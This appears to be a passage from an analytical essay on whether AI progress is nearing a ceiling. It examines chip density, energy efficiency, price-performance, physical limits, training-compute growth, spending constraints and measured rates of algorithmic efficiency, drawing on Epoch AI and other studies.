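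Growth in transistor density has slowed. In the historical data, density doubled every 33 months. In NVIDIA's chips, it doubled about every three years between 2016 and 2022, and the next doubling took up to four years. Ho and colleagues cite a 2022 industry roadmap in which the spacing between neighbouring transistor gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. If density depended on this spacing alone, it would rise by just 60%, though manufacturers can save space in other ways, such as stacking transistors.

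### Energy per operation

Koomey's law is the energy counterpart of Moore's law. The number of operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000, and every 2.7 years after that. The end of Dennard scaling explains at least part of the slowdown. As the table above shows, each generation of smaller transistors used to reduce the energy per switch by 65%, but now that voltage no longer falls, the reduction is only 29%.

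The energy efficiency of AI chips has improved somewhat faster. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that it doubles about every two years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, also gives 40% a year but calls this a doubling every 2.7 years, which would be only 29% a year. In its own example, NVIDIA's B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did four years earlier, or about 32% more each year. This lower rate could be a mild slowdown, but two chips are too few to establish one.

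Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, measured 16-bit operations per watt for the fastest NVIDIA data-centre chip of each year and found faster growth, of 55% a year from 2007 to 2025. Their series includes the gain from circuits built specially for AI, so it measures better design as well as better transistors. Power use per chip still rose, from 171 watts for the first chip in the series to 1,100 watts for the last.

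### Price-performance

Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. For each quarter, it divides the combined performance of the chips sold by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. To keep lower precision from exaggerating the result, it multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so an operation on 4-bit numbers counts a quarter as much as one on 16-bit numbers.

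Price-performance grew at only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when most buyers were still choosing the H100 or closely related chips. It then grew at about 100% a year as they switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. A forecaster who fitted a logistic curve in mid-2024 could easily have mistaken a lull between chip generations for a ceiling.

Performance per dollar shows no sign of slowing over a longer period either. NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, in constant dollars, but has about 200 times the performance. This makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, which is also growth of 49% a year over nine years. Other estimates are lower. Del Sozzo and colleagues found growth of 41% a year in 16-bit operations per dollar since 2007, and Epoch AI's overview gives a doubling every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year. The differences reflect the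 choice of chips and number formats more than any change over time.

These prices also include profit. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e gives 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners directly while other companies pay NVIDIA's margin. More competition could therefore raise performance per dollar without technical progress, and a chip shortage could hold it down even as the technology improves.

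### Where a thousandfold gain came from

Estimates of how fast whole AI chips are speeding up range from 36% to 138% a year. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* gives the lowest estimate, which is for 16-bit arithmetic and treats the gain from specialised circuits separately. Epoch AI's overview puts growth since 2015 at about 60% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues found 62% a year for 16-bit arithmetic across 102 NVIDIA chips, pooling ordinary and specialised circuits.

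The highest figure is "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In 2024 NVIDIA presented a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. But the first number is for 16-bit arithmetic and the second is for 4-bit arithmetic on matrices in which at least half the numbers are zero. Combining these facts with the transistor counts and areas above gives a rough breakdown:

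| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 4 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 |
| More transistors per mm² | 4.8 |
| More silicon in each chip | 2.8 |
| Everything else, mainly specialised circuits | 9.7 |

The factors multiply to about 1,050. On a logarithmic scale, smaller transistors account for less than a quarter of the gain. (If the B200's dies are slightly smaller than the maximum, its density is higher and the two middle factors shift a little, but their product stays the same.)

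The largest factor comes mostly from tensor cores, which NVIDIA introduced in 2017. An ordinary core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. A first-generation tensor core did 64 such pairs of operations per cycle, enough to multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third. Later versions handle larger matrices.

Some of these gains can't happen again. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, but two more halvings would reduce 4-bit numbers to a single bit, and Epoch AI sees "little or no room to shrink further". Chips can gain from skipping zeros only once. Del Sozzo and colleagues therefore reject Huang's law as a guide to future growth.

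Specialised circuits have more room for improvement. Ho and colleagues divided the H100's 80 billion transistors by the number of 16-bit operations it does per clock cycle and got about 148,000 transistors per operation. A bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. If a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, as they assume, that third uses about ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare multiplier. Designers can't remove all of this overhead, because a chip also needs circuits to fetch data and control the calculation.

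The newest chips still do more arithmetic per transistor than their predecessors. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports that Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell for training and 5 times as fast for inference (running a finished model), both with 4-bit numbers, but has only 1.6 times as many transistors. The training figure is the safer comparison because NVIDIA attributes part of the inference speed to a new compression feature. By the training figure, Rubin does about 2.2 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per transistor, a gain that does not come from lower precision.

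To make room for 4-bit arithmetic, NVIDIA has cut back the 64-bit circuits that many scientific simulations need. The 64-bit speed of its best chips peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since. By 2025 AMD's best chip was 63 times as fast as NVIDIA's at 64 bits, although the two were close at 16 bits. Both companies could have kept improving 64-bit arithmetic, so the decline reflects customer demand and is not evidence of a physical limit.

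Memory is a more serious concern for AI. Across the 102 NVIDIA chips, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.4 years, while the rate at which chips can read their main memory doubled only every 3.4 years. A chip that has to wait for data can't reach its advertised speed, so growth in peak speed may overstate growth in useful work. It can also understate that growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6×.

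Manufacturers can also add silicon by joining dies into one chip and then linking chips together. NVIDIA links 72 Rubin chips in a cabinet so that they behave like a single processor. The leading AI supercomputers, which combine many thousands of chips, have become 2.5 times as fast each year since 2019, according to Epoch AI. That growth is faster than any of the estimates for single chips, including Huang's law. But two dies cost more to make and use more power than one, so joining them makes a chip faster without necessarily making arithmetic cheaper. Companies can keep adding silicon as long as they can pay for it and supply the power.

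### How much room physics leaves

The most basic limit on energy comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10^−21, which is kT without the ln 2, but this hardly affects their estimates.) Ho and colleagues calculate that a very lean circuit switches about 30 transistors to multiply two 4-bit numbers. If each switch erases one bit at Landauer's limit, a chip could be about 500,000 times as energy-efficient as the H100.

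Real chips will stop well short of that. A transistor operating at the limit would make constant errors, and reliable switching takes 10 to 100 times as much energy. The wires between transistors also use energy every time they charge. Ho and colleagues therefore add up two costs for each operation:

energy = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

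They allowed the number of switches, for example, to range from 30 to 3,000 and the voltage from 0.1 to 0.6 volts. With every input set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, switching and wiring each used about 5 × 10^−17 joules. They then drew random values from all the ranges. The typical result was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, which they estimate is 207 times as efficient as the H100 after adjusting for precision.

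Efficiency could still improve by an estimated 207-fold, give or take a factor of about five, so the range is roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold. A 207-fold gain is 7.7 doublings. Starting from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the limit around 2038 if efficiency doubles every 2.1 years, and around 2043 if it doubles every 2.7 years. The factor-of-five uncertainty moves these dates five or six years earlier or later.

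Limits on energy efficiency eventually limit how far the price of computation can fall. When Ho and colleagues wrote, an H100 cost about $30,000, and running it for five years used about $3,000 of electricity. If chips became free but no more energy-efficient, computation would be 11 times cheaper. If computation per dollar grew 49% a year, that would take only six years. If chips also became 207 times as energy-efficient, computation would be about 2,300 times cheaper, which would take 19 years at the same rate. Both estimates assume constant electricity prices.

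*Predicting GPU performance* (Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, 2022) found much less room for growth in speed. It modelled the 32-bit speed of almost 2,000 GPUs from their transistor size and number of cores, and predicted that progress would stop between 2027 and 2035, when transistors can't shrink any further, at 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second. The H100's ordinary circuits do about 0.7 × 10^14, which leaves a factor of between 1.5 and 15. But its tensor cores already do about 5 × 10^14 with a shortened 32-bit format, and NVIDIA has since started joining two dies in one chip. A ceiling based on shrinking transistors doesn't limit either of these.

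Ho and colleagues' ceiling also applies only to chips that keep memory and logic separate, calculate with electric charge and lose the energy of each switch as heat. It leaves out optical connections, circuits that calculate inside the memory, and reversible computing. Reversible computing recovers much of the switching energy, and in principle Landauer's limit doesn't apply to it because it erases almost no information. None of these has replaced conventional chips in AI, and Ho and colleagues consider reversible circuits very hard to build with today's technology.

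## Training compute: spending, chips, power and time

Chip performance per dollar rises by about 50% a year, so most of the growth in training compute comes from developers buying more chips and running them for longer. Forecasters can calculate limits today for some of these sources of growth, but not for chip performance or algorithms.

### The factors and their limits

The compute in a single training run is a product of five factors:

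training compute = spending on chips × peak FLOP per second per dollar × share of the chips in the run × utilisation × length of the run in seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice. Suppose a company has bought 500,000 H100s, each of which does about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. It uses a fifth of them for one training run, which reaches 40% utilisation and lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The run uses 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

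The simpler formula used earlier, the cost of a run times price-performance, gives the same answer because the cost of a run already reflects how many chips it uses and for how long. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counted costs this way and found they had grown 2.4× a year since 2016. Multiplying that figure by growth in run length would count the growth in run length twice.

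Epoch AI has measured the physical factors behind the growth in large models' training compute since 2018. The number of chips per run grew 1.69× a year (41% of the growth on a logarithmic scale), run length 1.53× (33%) and chip speed 1.41× (27%). Utilisation grew only about 1.1× a year in the 22 models with data.

| Factor | Recent growth per year | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | 4× (Anthropic), 3× (OpenAI) | Some share of world output |
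| Price-performance | 1.49× | Physical, far off |
| Share of chips in one run | Unknown | 100% |
| Utilisation | 1.1× | 100% |
| Length of run | 1.4× since 2020 | Roughly 9 months |

The last three factors can't contribute much more. The company in the example could at most raise its share of chips fivefold, its utilisation 2.5-fold and its run length 2.7-fold. Together these would multiply training compute by 34, which is a little over two years of growth at 5× a year, and the company would have no chips left to serve customers. Further growth has to come from spending and better chips.

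The limit on run length is economic. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, argue that a developer who starts a very long run will lose to one who starts later with better chips and algorithms, and they put the limit at 14 to 15 months. A simplified version of the trade-off shows why. If a model is due on a fixed date, a run of L years has to start L years earlier, with older technology. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, the effective compute of the run is proportional to

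L × exp(−gL)

This is greatest when L = 1/g. With price-performance growing 1.49× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, g is 0.40 + 1.10 = 1.5, so the best length is eight months. If algorithmic efficiency grows 10× a year, the best length falls to four and a half months. Developers who can add new chips and methods during a run can train for longer.

Epoch AI puts the limit on training run length at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If the other factors kept growing as before, growth in training compute would then fall from 5× a year to about 3.6× and stay there. On a logarithmic axis, training compute would follow a straight line and then a less steep one.

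### From 20-month doublings to fivefold years

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010, in line with Moore's law. After deep learning took off in the early 2010s, it doubled about every six months, or grew about 4× a year. From late 2015, companies also trained some models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest. The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve always falls, so no single logistic curve can describe this history.

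In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as much data and recommended 4–5× a year as a summary of growth in training compute. For models that were among the ten largest when they came out, compute had grown 5.3× a year since 2010, but the researchers found strong evidence that this growth had slowed to 4.2× a year in about 2018. Including two Go-playing systems that used unusually large amounts of compute lowered the later rate to 3.3×. The researchers tested a plain exponential, exponentials with a change in growth rate or a jump, and a hyperbola, but not a logistic. Of the curves they tested, the hyperbola fitted the largest models worst.

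Up to mid-2020, the training compute of the largest models grew 6.9× a year. Slowing from 6.9× to 4.2× a year cuts the continuous growth rate from 1.93 to 1.44, or by 26%. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls by the fraction of the ceiling already reached, so training compute would have been at 26% of its ceiling, with less than fourfold growth left. But OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest model of mid-2020, used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26, or 1,700 times as much.

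Epoch AI tentatively suggests that growth slowed because developers had to start building large clusters for training. Early deep learning experiments were small relative to what existing hardware could handle, so developers could scale up very quickly until they needed purpose-built clusters, at around 10^22 FLOP. After that, growth was limited by how fast they could build them.

The 4–5× range also correctly predicted the scale of Grok 4. Starting from Google's Gemini Ultra, which used 5 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, it implies between 4.5 and 6.5 × 10^26 for July 2025, and Grok 4 falls inside that range. A year later the trend implied at least 2 × 10^27, but Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Either developers had trained bigger models without publishing the figures, or growth had paused.

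### Under 10^26

Anthropic's Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 FLOP, and that outside estimates have typically been too high. That is at most a fifth of Grok 4's compute and at most twice Gemini Ultra's. backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the stage of training after pretraining.

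Outsiders infer a model's compute from clues such as its price and the chips its developer owns. Vladimir Nesov, who makes such estimates and replied to that post, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He now thinks the company used about half as many chips as that guess assumed. The post's claim covers only "most" models, and Nesov suspects that the largest, Mythos and Fable, did exceed 10^26 FLOP.

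Errors in outsiders' estimates of training compute distort the fitted growth rate if they change over time. If outsiders overestimate every model by the same factor, correcting the estimates lowers the line on a logarithmic chart but doesn't change its slope. If their estimates were right in 2020 but four times too high in 2026, because companies now publish less, true growth of 4× a year would look like 5×.

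Estimation errors affect a fitted ceiling much more. Even a 5% error in the last data point can shift the ceiling widely, and here the latest data points may be off several-fold. Correcting only the Claude estimates would also bend the end of the series downward, making a logistic fit better even though AI development hadn't changed.

A developer that does a small training run may still be able to afford a bigger one. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million hours on an H100. At $2 an hour, that costs $140 million, or about 0.35% of the $40 billion a year that Anthropic now spends on compute. The company could train a model with a hundred times as much compute for about a third of that yearly spending, if it had enough chips in one network and thought the result worth the cost.

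So far, AI companies have mostly found better uses for their chips than large training runs. Better algorithms have made those runs less necessary, and companies also need compute for customers and experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes an earlier pause in the growth of pretraining to two temporary causes: developers had run short of GPUs, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

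Developers may also hold back on purpose. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies stop at common limits until they can understand and monitor their models better. Compute per model would then flatten for as long as the companies waited, but forecasters couldn't use that plateau to estimate how much compute is physically or economically possible.

### Slower growth or a ceiling?

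Chip sales provide evidence of compute growth even when details of individual models are secret. Josh You of Epoch AI finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. It grew about 6× in 2023, after ChatGPT's release and when NVIDIA's H100 was newly on sale.

There are some signs of further slowing since 2024, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the signs aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. NVIDIA had just begun to ship its Rubin chips, and Epoch AI notes that the company had recorded no sales of them by the end of July.

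The installed stock of chips is the sum of past sales, and it can slow down simply because an unusual surge is over. In this invented example, the stock starts at 1, sales jump sixfold in year 1 and then grow 2.5× a year forever:

| Year | Added during the year | Stock at year end | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.00× |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 4.00× |
| 2 | 15 | 23 | 2.88× |
| 3 | 37.5 | 60.5 | 2.63× |
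| 4 | 93.8 | 154 | 2.55× |

The growth of the stock falls every year from year 1 on, although nothing limits it. Putting the stocks of years 0, 1 and 2 into the three-reading formula would give a ceiling of 48, which the stock passes in year 3.

The actual stock of AI computing power has grown 3.3× a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the stock's growth will slow towards 2.5× too, and that slowdown wouldn't by itself be evidence of saturation.

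Sales are more informative than the stock. If the stock follows a logistic curve and has reached a fraction u of its ceiling, then

growth rate of the stock = r(1 − u)

growth rate of sales = r(1 − 2u)

Sales therefore slow down twice as much as the stock. They stop growing when the stock reaches half its ceiling and shrink after that. The possible explanations for a slowdown leave different traces:

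| Explanation | Growth rate of sales | Growth rate of stock |
|---|---|---|
| Slower exponential | Drops once, then holds | Drifts down to the new rate of sales |
| Temporary surge | Jumps, then returns to its old rate | Rises, then drifts back down |
| Logistic stock | Keeps falling, to zero and below | Keeps falling, half as fast |

The data since 2023 look like a surge followed by a roughly constant rate. They could still fit the early stage of a logistic curve, because at 5% of the ceiling, sales would be growing only a tenth more slowly than at the start. The evidence for a ceiling would be sales growth that kept falling through several chip generations, including in the months after a major launch.

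If chip sales slowed, prices would help to identify the cause. Prices should fall if buyers had all the chips they wanted, but stay high if factories or electricity were in short supply. For now, demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

### Power, factories, data and delay

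*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be feasible by 2030. It assumed that runs would last two to nine months and that one company could obtain 10 to 40% of the available chips and distributed power. It found that electric power was the tightest limit, followed by chip manufacturing, and that data and communication delays were less restrictive.

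In 2024, data-centre campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts were still plans. By mid-2026 the largest site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1.1 gigawatts of power and the computing power of 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation for nine months, it could do about 6.6 × 10^27 FLOP, or 13 times the compute used to train Grok 4. A lack of large enough data centres therefore doesn't explain why Grok 4 still holds the record for training compute.

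A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take a site with 30 times the computing power of the largest so far. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, it would grow 30-fold by about the middle of 2029, so the 2024 estimate is still on schedule. But even if chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, that site would draw about 13 gigawatts, far more than the campuses in the 2024 plans. Developers would probably have to spread the run over several sites or use lower-precision arithmetic.

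The leading AI developers have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's chip output. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about 4× a year. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of it that year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If together they kept growing 4× a year while the total grew 3×, they would use all of it within about five years and could then grow only as fast as the total.

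For data, a common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes 6 operations per parameter (adjustable number in the model) for each token of text, and works best with about 20 tokens per parameter. The number of tokens D for a run of C operations is then

D = √(20C/6)

A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, and one of 2 × 10^29 needs about 800 trillion, which is more than the indexed web holds by Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 500 trillion words. Because the number of tokens needed grows only with the square root of compute, running out of text slows pretraining gradually. Developers can repeat text, though each repetition helps less, or add images, video and machine-written text. They have also shifted effort to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. This depends more on good tasks and ways to score the attempts than on new text.

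The last physical limit is that training steps must run one after another. The chips process a batch of text, exchange results and adjust the model's parameters before starting the next batch. More chips can handle a bigger batch, but beyond some size, making batches bigger improves the model little. Suppose each step takes at least one second and batches stop being useful above 60 million tokens. A nine-month run could then complete at most 24 million steps and process 1.4 × 10^15 tokens, which by the rule above corresponds to 6 × 10^29 FLOP. Spreading a run over several sites to find enough electricity lowers this limit, because chips in distant data centres take longer to exchange results.

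Reinforcement learning can make the waiting worse. If a model takes a day to attempt a task, it can build on the results of earlier attempts only about 270 times in nine months, no matter how many attempts run in parallel.

### How many doublings can the world pay for?

The best argument for a ceiling on training compute is that money is limited, which the 2024 study mostly left aside. Annual investment in AI can't exceed world output, which is about $120 trillion a year.

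Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of the total. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 each. The world's stock tripled in a year to about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, an increase of nearly 11 million. At New Carlisle's price, that increase comes to roughly $530 billion. The next table shows how many doublings separate this sum, and the $40 billion a year that Anthropic spends, from different shares of today's world output.

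| Share of world output | Amount per year | Doublings, whole industry | Doublings, Anthropic alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.2 trillion | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| 5% | $6 trillion | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| 10% | $12 trillion | 4.5 | 8.2 |

Chip sales, measured in computing power, have grown 2.5× a year, while performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year. Spending on chips has therefore grown about 1.7× a year, doubling every 16 months. At that rate, the industry's spending would reach 1% of world output in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 10% in 2031. Anthropic's spending doubles every six months. If that continued and other buyers left it enough chips, its spending would reach 1% of world output in about two and a half years and 10% in just over four.

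The logistic argument is strongest for spending, which has a known ceiling, like the market shares in Fisher and Pry's model. Spending can double fewer than seven times between 1% and 100% of world output. If AI doubled the world economy, that would allow only one more doubling.

The practical limit on spending is lower, and investors may reach it suddenly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, draw on savings or raise money from investors to keep expanding.

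Compute spending can't keep growing unless revenue eventually follows. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) put annualised revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic therefore spends about 60 cents on compute for each dollar it earns. At that ratio, compute spending of 1% of world output would require $2 trillion of revenue, almost 20 times what the two companies earn together. If revenue falls short, spending could peak and then fall instead of levelling off at a ceiling.

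Training compute could keep growing exponentially even if spending grew only as fast as the world economy. With spending growing about 3% a year and price-performance still growing 1.49× a year, the compute developers could buy would double every 19 months. Training compute would then return to its pre-2010 trend, growing much more slowly than now, until chips reached their own limits. In 2022, Epoch AI expected doublings at that stage to take substantially longer than 20 months, because it assumed slower hardware progress.

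### Earlier predictions of a slowdown

In 2018, OpenAI researchers found that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. In the best-known forecast of a compute slowdown, *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) argued that this growth couldn't last because training was expensive, chips were scarce and very large runs were hard to coordinate. They wrote that the slowdown "may have already begun". They calculated that by the end of 2025, a single model on the trend line would need every GPU in every data centre for three years.

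They were right about that trend, though the prediction was easy by then. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* had already pointed out that staying on the trend line would have required an experiment with about 100 times GPT-3's compute.

The argument did much worse as a forecast. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest known training run grew about 4.3× a year. Grok 4 used less than a thousandth of the compute that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could provide in three years, partly because demand grew more slowly than the old trend and partly because manufacturers made far more chips. Lohn and Musser identified the right constraints, but builders and investors had much more room to expand than the calculation suggested.

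Ryan Carey argued in 2018 that compute couldn't keep growing so much faster than Moore's law for many more years, but it did for at least seven. *On AI and Compute* summarises Ben Garfinkel's more pessimistic conclusion that if huge increases in compute were behind recent progress, AI couldn't keep advancing at that pace. That slowdown hasn't happened either, and some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less compute than Grok 4.

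More recently, Epoch AI argued in 2025 from construction times that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power would add about a year to the time between deciding on an expansion and switching it on. That would move the first trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. If a tenfold increase now takes two years, it would take three, and growth would fall from 3.2× a year to 2.2×. This would be another slower exponential with no ceiling. So far, the computing power of the largest single site has kept doubling every seven months. But New Carlisle has only seven times the computing power of the site that held the record in September 2024, so the industry has not yet completed the first tenfold increase since then.

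## Algorithmic efficiency: measured rates and possible limits

Money, factories and electricity limit how much compute developers can buy. How much they get out of that compute depends on algorithmic efficiency, which is the hardest input to measure because nobody can count it like chips or dollars.

### Fixed performance, falling compute

Researchers measure efficiency by picking a level of performance and estimating how much compute each year's methods need to reach it. For language models, that level is often a particular pretraining loss. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over a text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

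The loss falls as training compute C grows, roughly according to a scaling law:

L = L∞ + k(aC)^(−γ)

Here L∞ is the floor on the loss, k and γ (gamma) set how quickly the loss approaches it, and a is algorithmic efficiency, which equals 1 in the base year. The product aC is effective compute. To find a new model's algorithmic efficiency, researchers calculate how much compute the base-year methods would have needed to reach the same loss, then divide that by the compute the model used.

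The loss has a floor because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no model can predict with certainty which name a novelist will choose for a character. The loss must therefore flatten eventually, even if efficiency keeps rising. In the example below, compute stays fixed, efficiency triples every year and the loss starts at 2.2. Its floor of 1.7 and γ of 0.15 are close to the values DeepMind published in 2022 for its Chinchilla scaling law.

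| Year | Efficiency | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 9 | 2.06 |
| 4 | 81 | 1.96 |
| 6 | 729 | 1.89 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 1.83 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1.80 |

Efficiency grows at the same rate throughout, but the loss falls by 0.14 in the first two years and by only 0.04 in the last two. A chart of the loss therefore makes progress seem to be running out.

### From 1.7× to 6× a year

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, made an early estimate of algorithmic progress in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They measured how much compute was needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network that helped start the deep learning boom, on the image-recognition test ImageNet. By 2019, a newer network could do so with 44 times less compute. Efficiency had doubled about every 16 months, or grown 1.7× a year, while Moore's law would have given an 11-fold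 gain over the same period. The measurement is clean, but it covers only one task at one level of accuracy.

In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI did the same for language models. They collected more than 200 test results for models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a more detailed version of the scaling law. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months), so efficiency grew 2.8× a year (1.8× to 5.3×). The common figure of 3× a year, cited in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), comes from this estimate. The estimate's main weakness is that later models had both better methods and more compute, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

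Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around this problem, and they measured what models can do instead of their loss. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single capability number for each model. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute F as follows:

capability = k log F + b

In this formula, k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe gave a separate estimate of k, which averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, so better methods account for a little over half of the growth.

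The sixfold figure is very uncertain because it depends on three families of four models each:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Efficiency growth per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

When compute adds less capability, the formula attributes more of the observed progress to better methods. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best methods for their compute instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×.

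Estimates based on capability are higher than those based on loss partly because they include training after pretraining. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* gave a best guess of 4.5× a year for useful tasks such as software engineering, and somewhat less than 3× for loss alone. Epoch AI's best guess of about 10× is higher still.

Some much larger figures measure different things. The figure in the title of *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* refers to how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, and a comment under the post gives 16× to 26× for some capability levels. Matching a capability is easier than reaching it first because developers can train on the outputs of stronger models. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained this way. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) converts a 280-fold fall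 in cost over two years into 4.1 doublings a year, compared with 0.75 for Hernandez and Brown's rate, and cautions that no single number applies to all of AI.

The three studies held different kinds of performance fixed, and the latest study's range of 1× to 50× includes both earlier estimates, so the rise from 1.7× to 2.8× to 6× doesn't establish that efficiency growth is accelerating. Each figure is an average growth rate. Forecasters can use it as a starting rate, but they can't infer from it whether efficiency growth is about to slow.

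### OpenAI's loss record

A record of one developer's models over time is better for spotting a slowdown. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives such a record for OpenAI's models, all scored on the same set of code from OpenAI's codebase, which the company had kept out of their training data. It also proposes loss as a shared measure for safety standards. The table below lists Pachocki's losses as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token.

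| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier pace, going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years.

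This rules out the claim that pretraining has plateaued, at least at OpenAI. The claim was reasonable a year ago. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.2's loss was little better than that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, but improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. A forecaster who fitted a curve at the end of 2025 would probably have put its floor near 0.9. The gas-discharge lamps that Sood and Tellis studied also had a flat stretch before a jump in performance.

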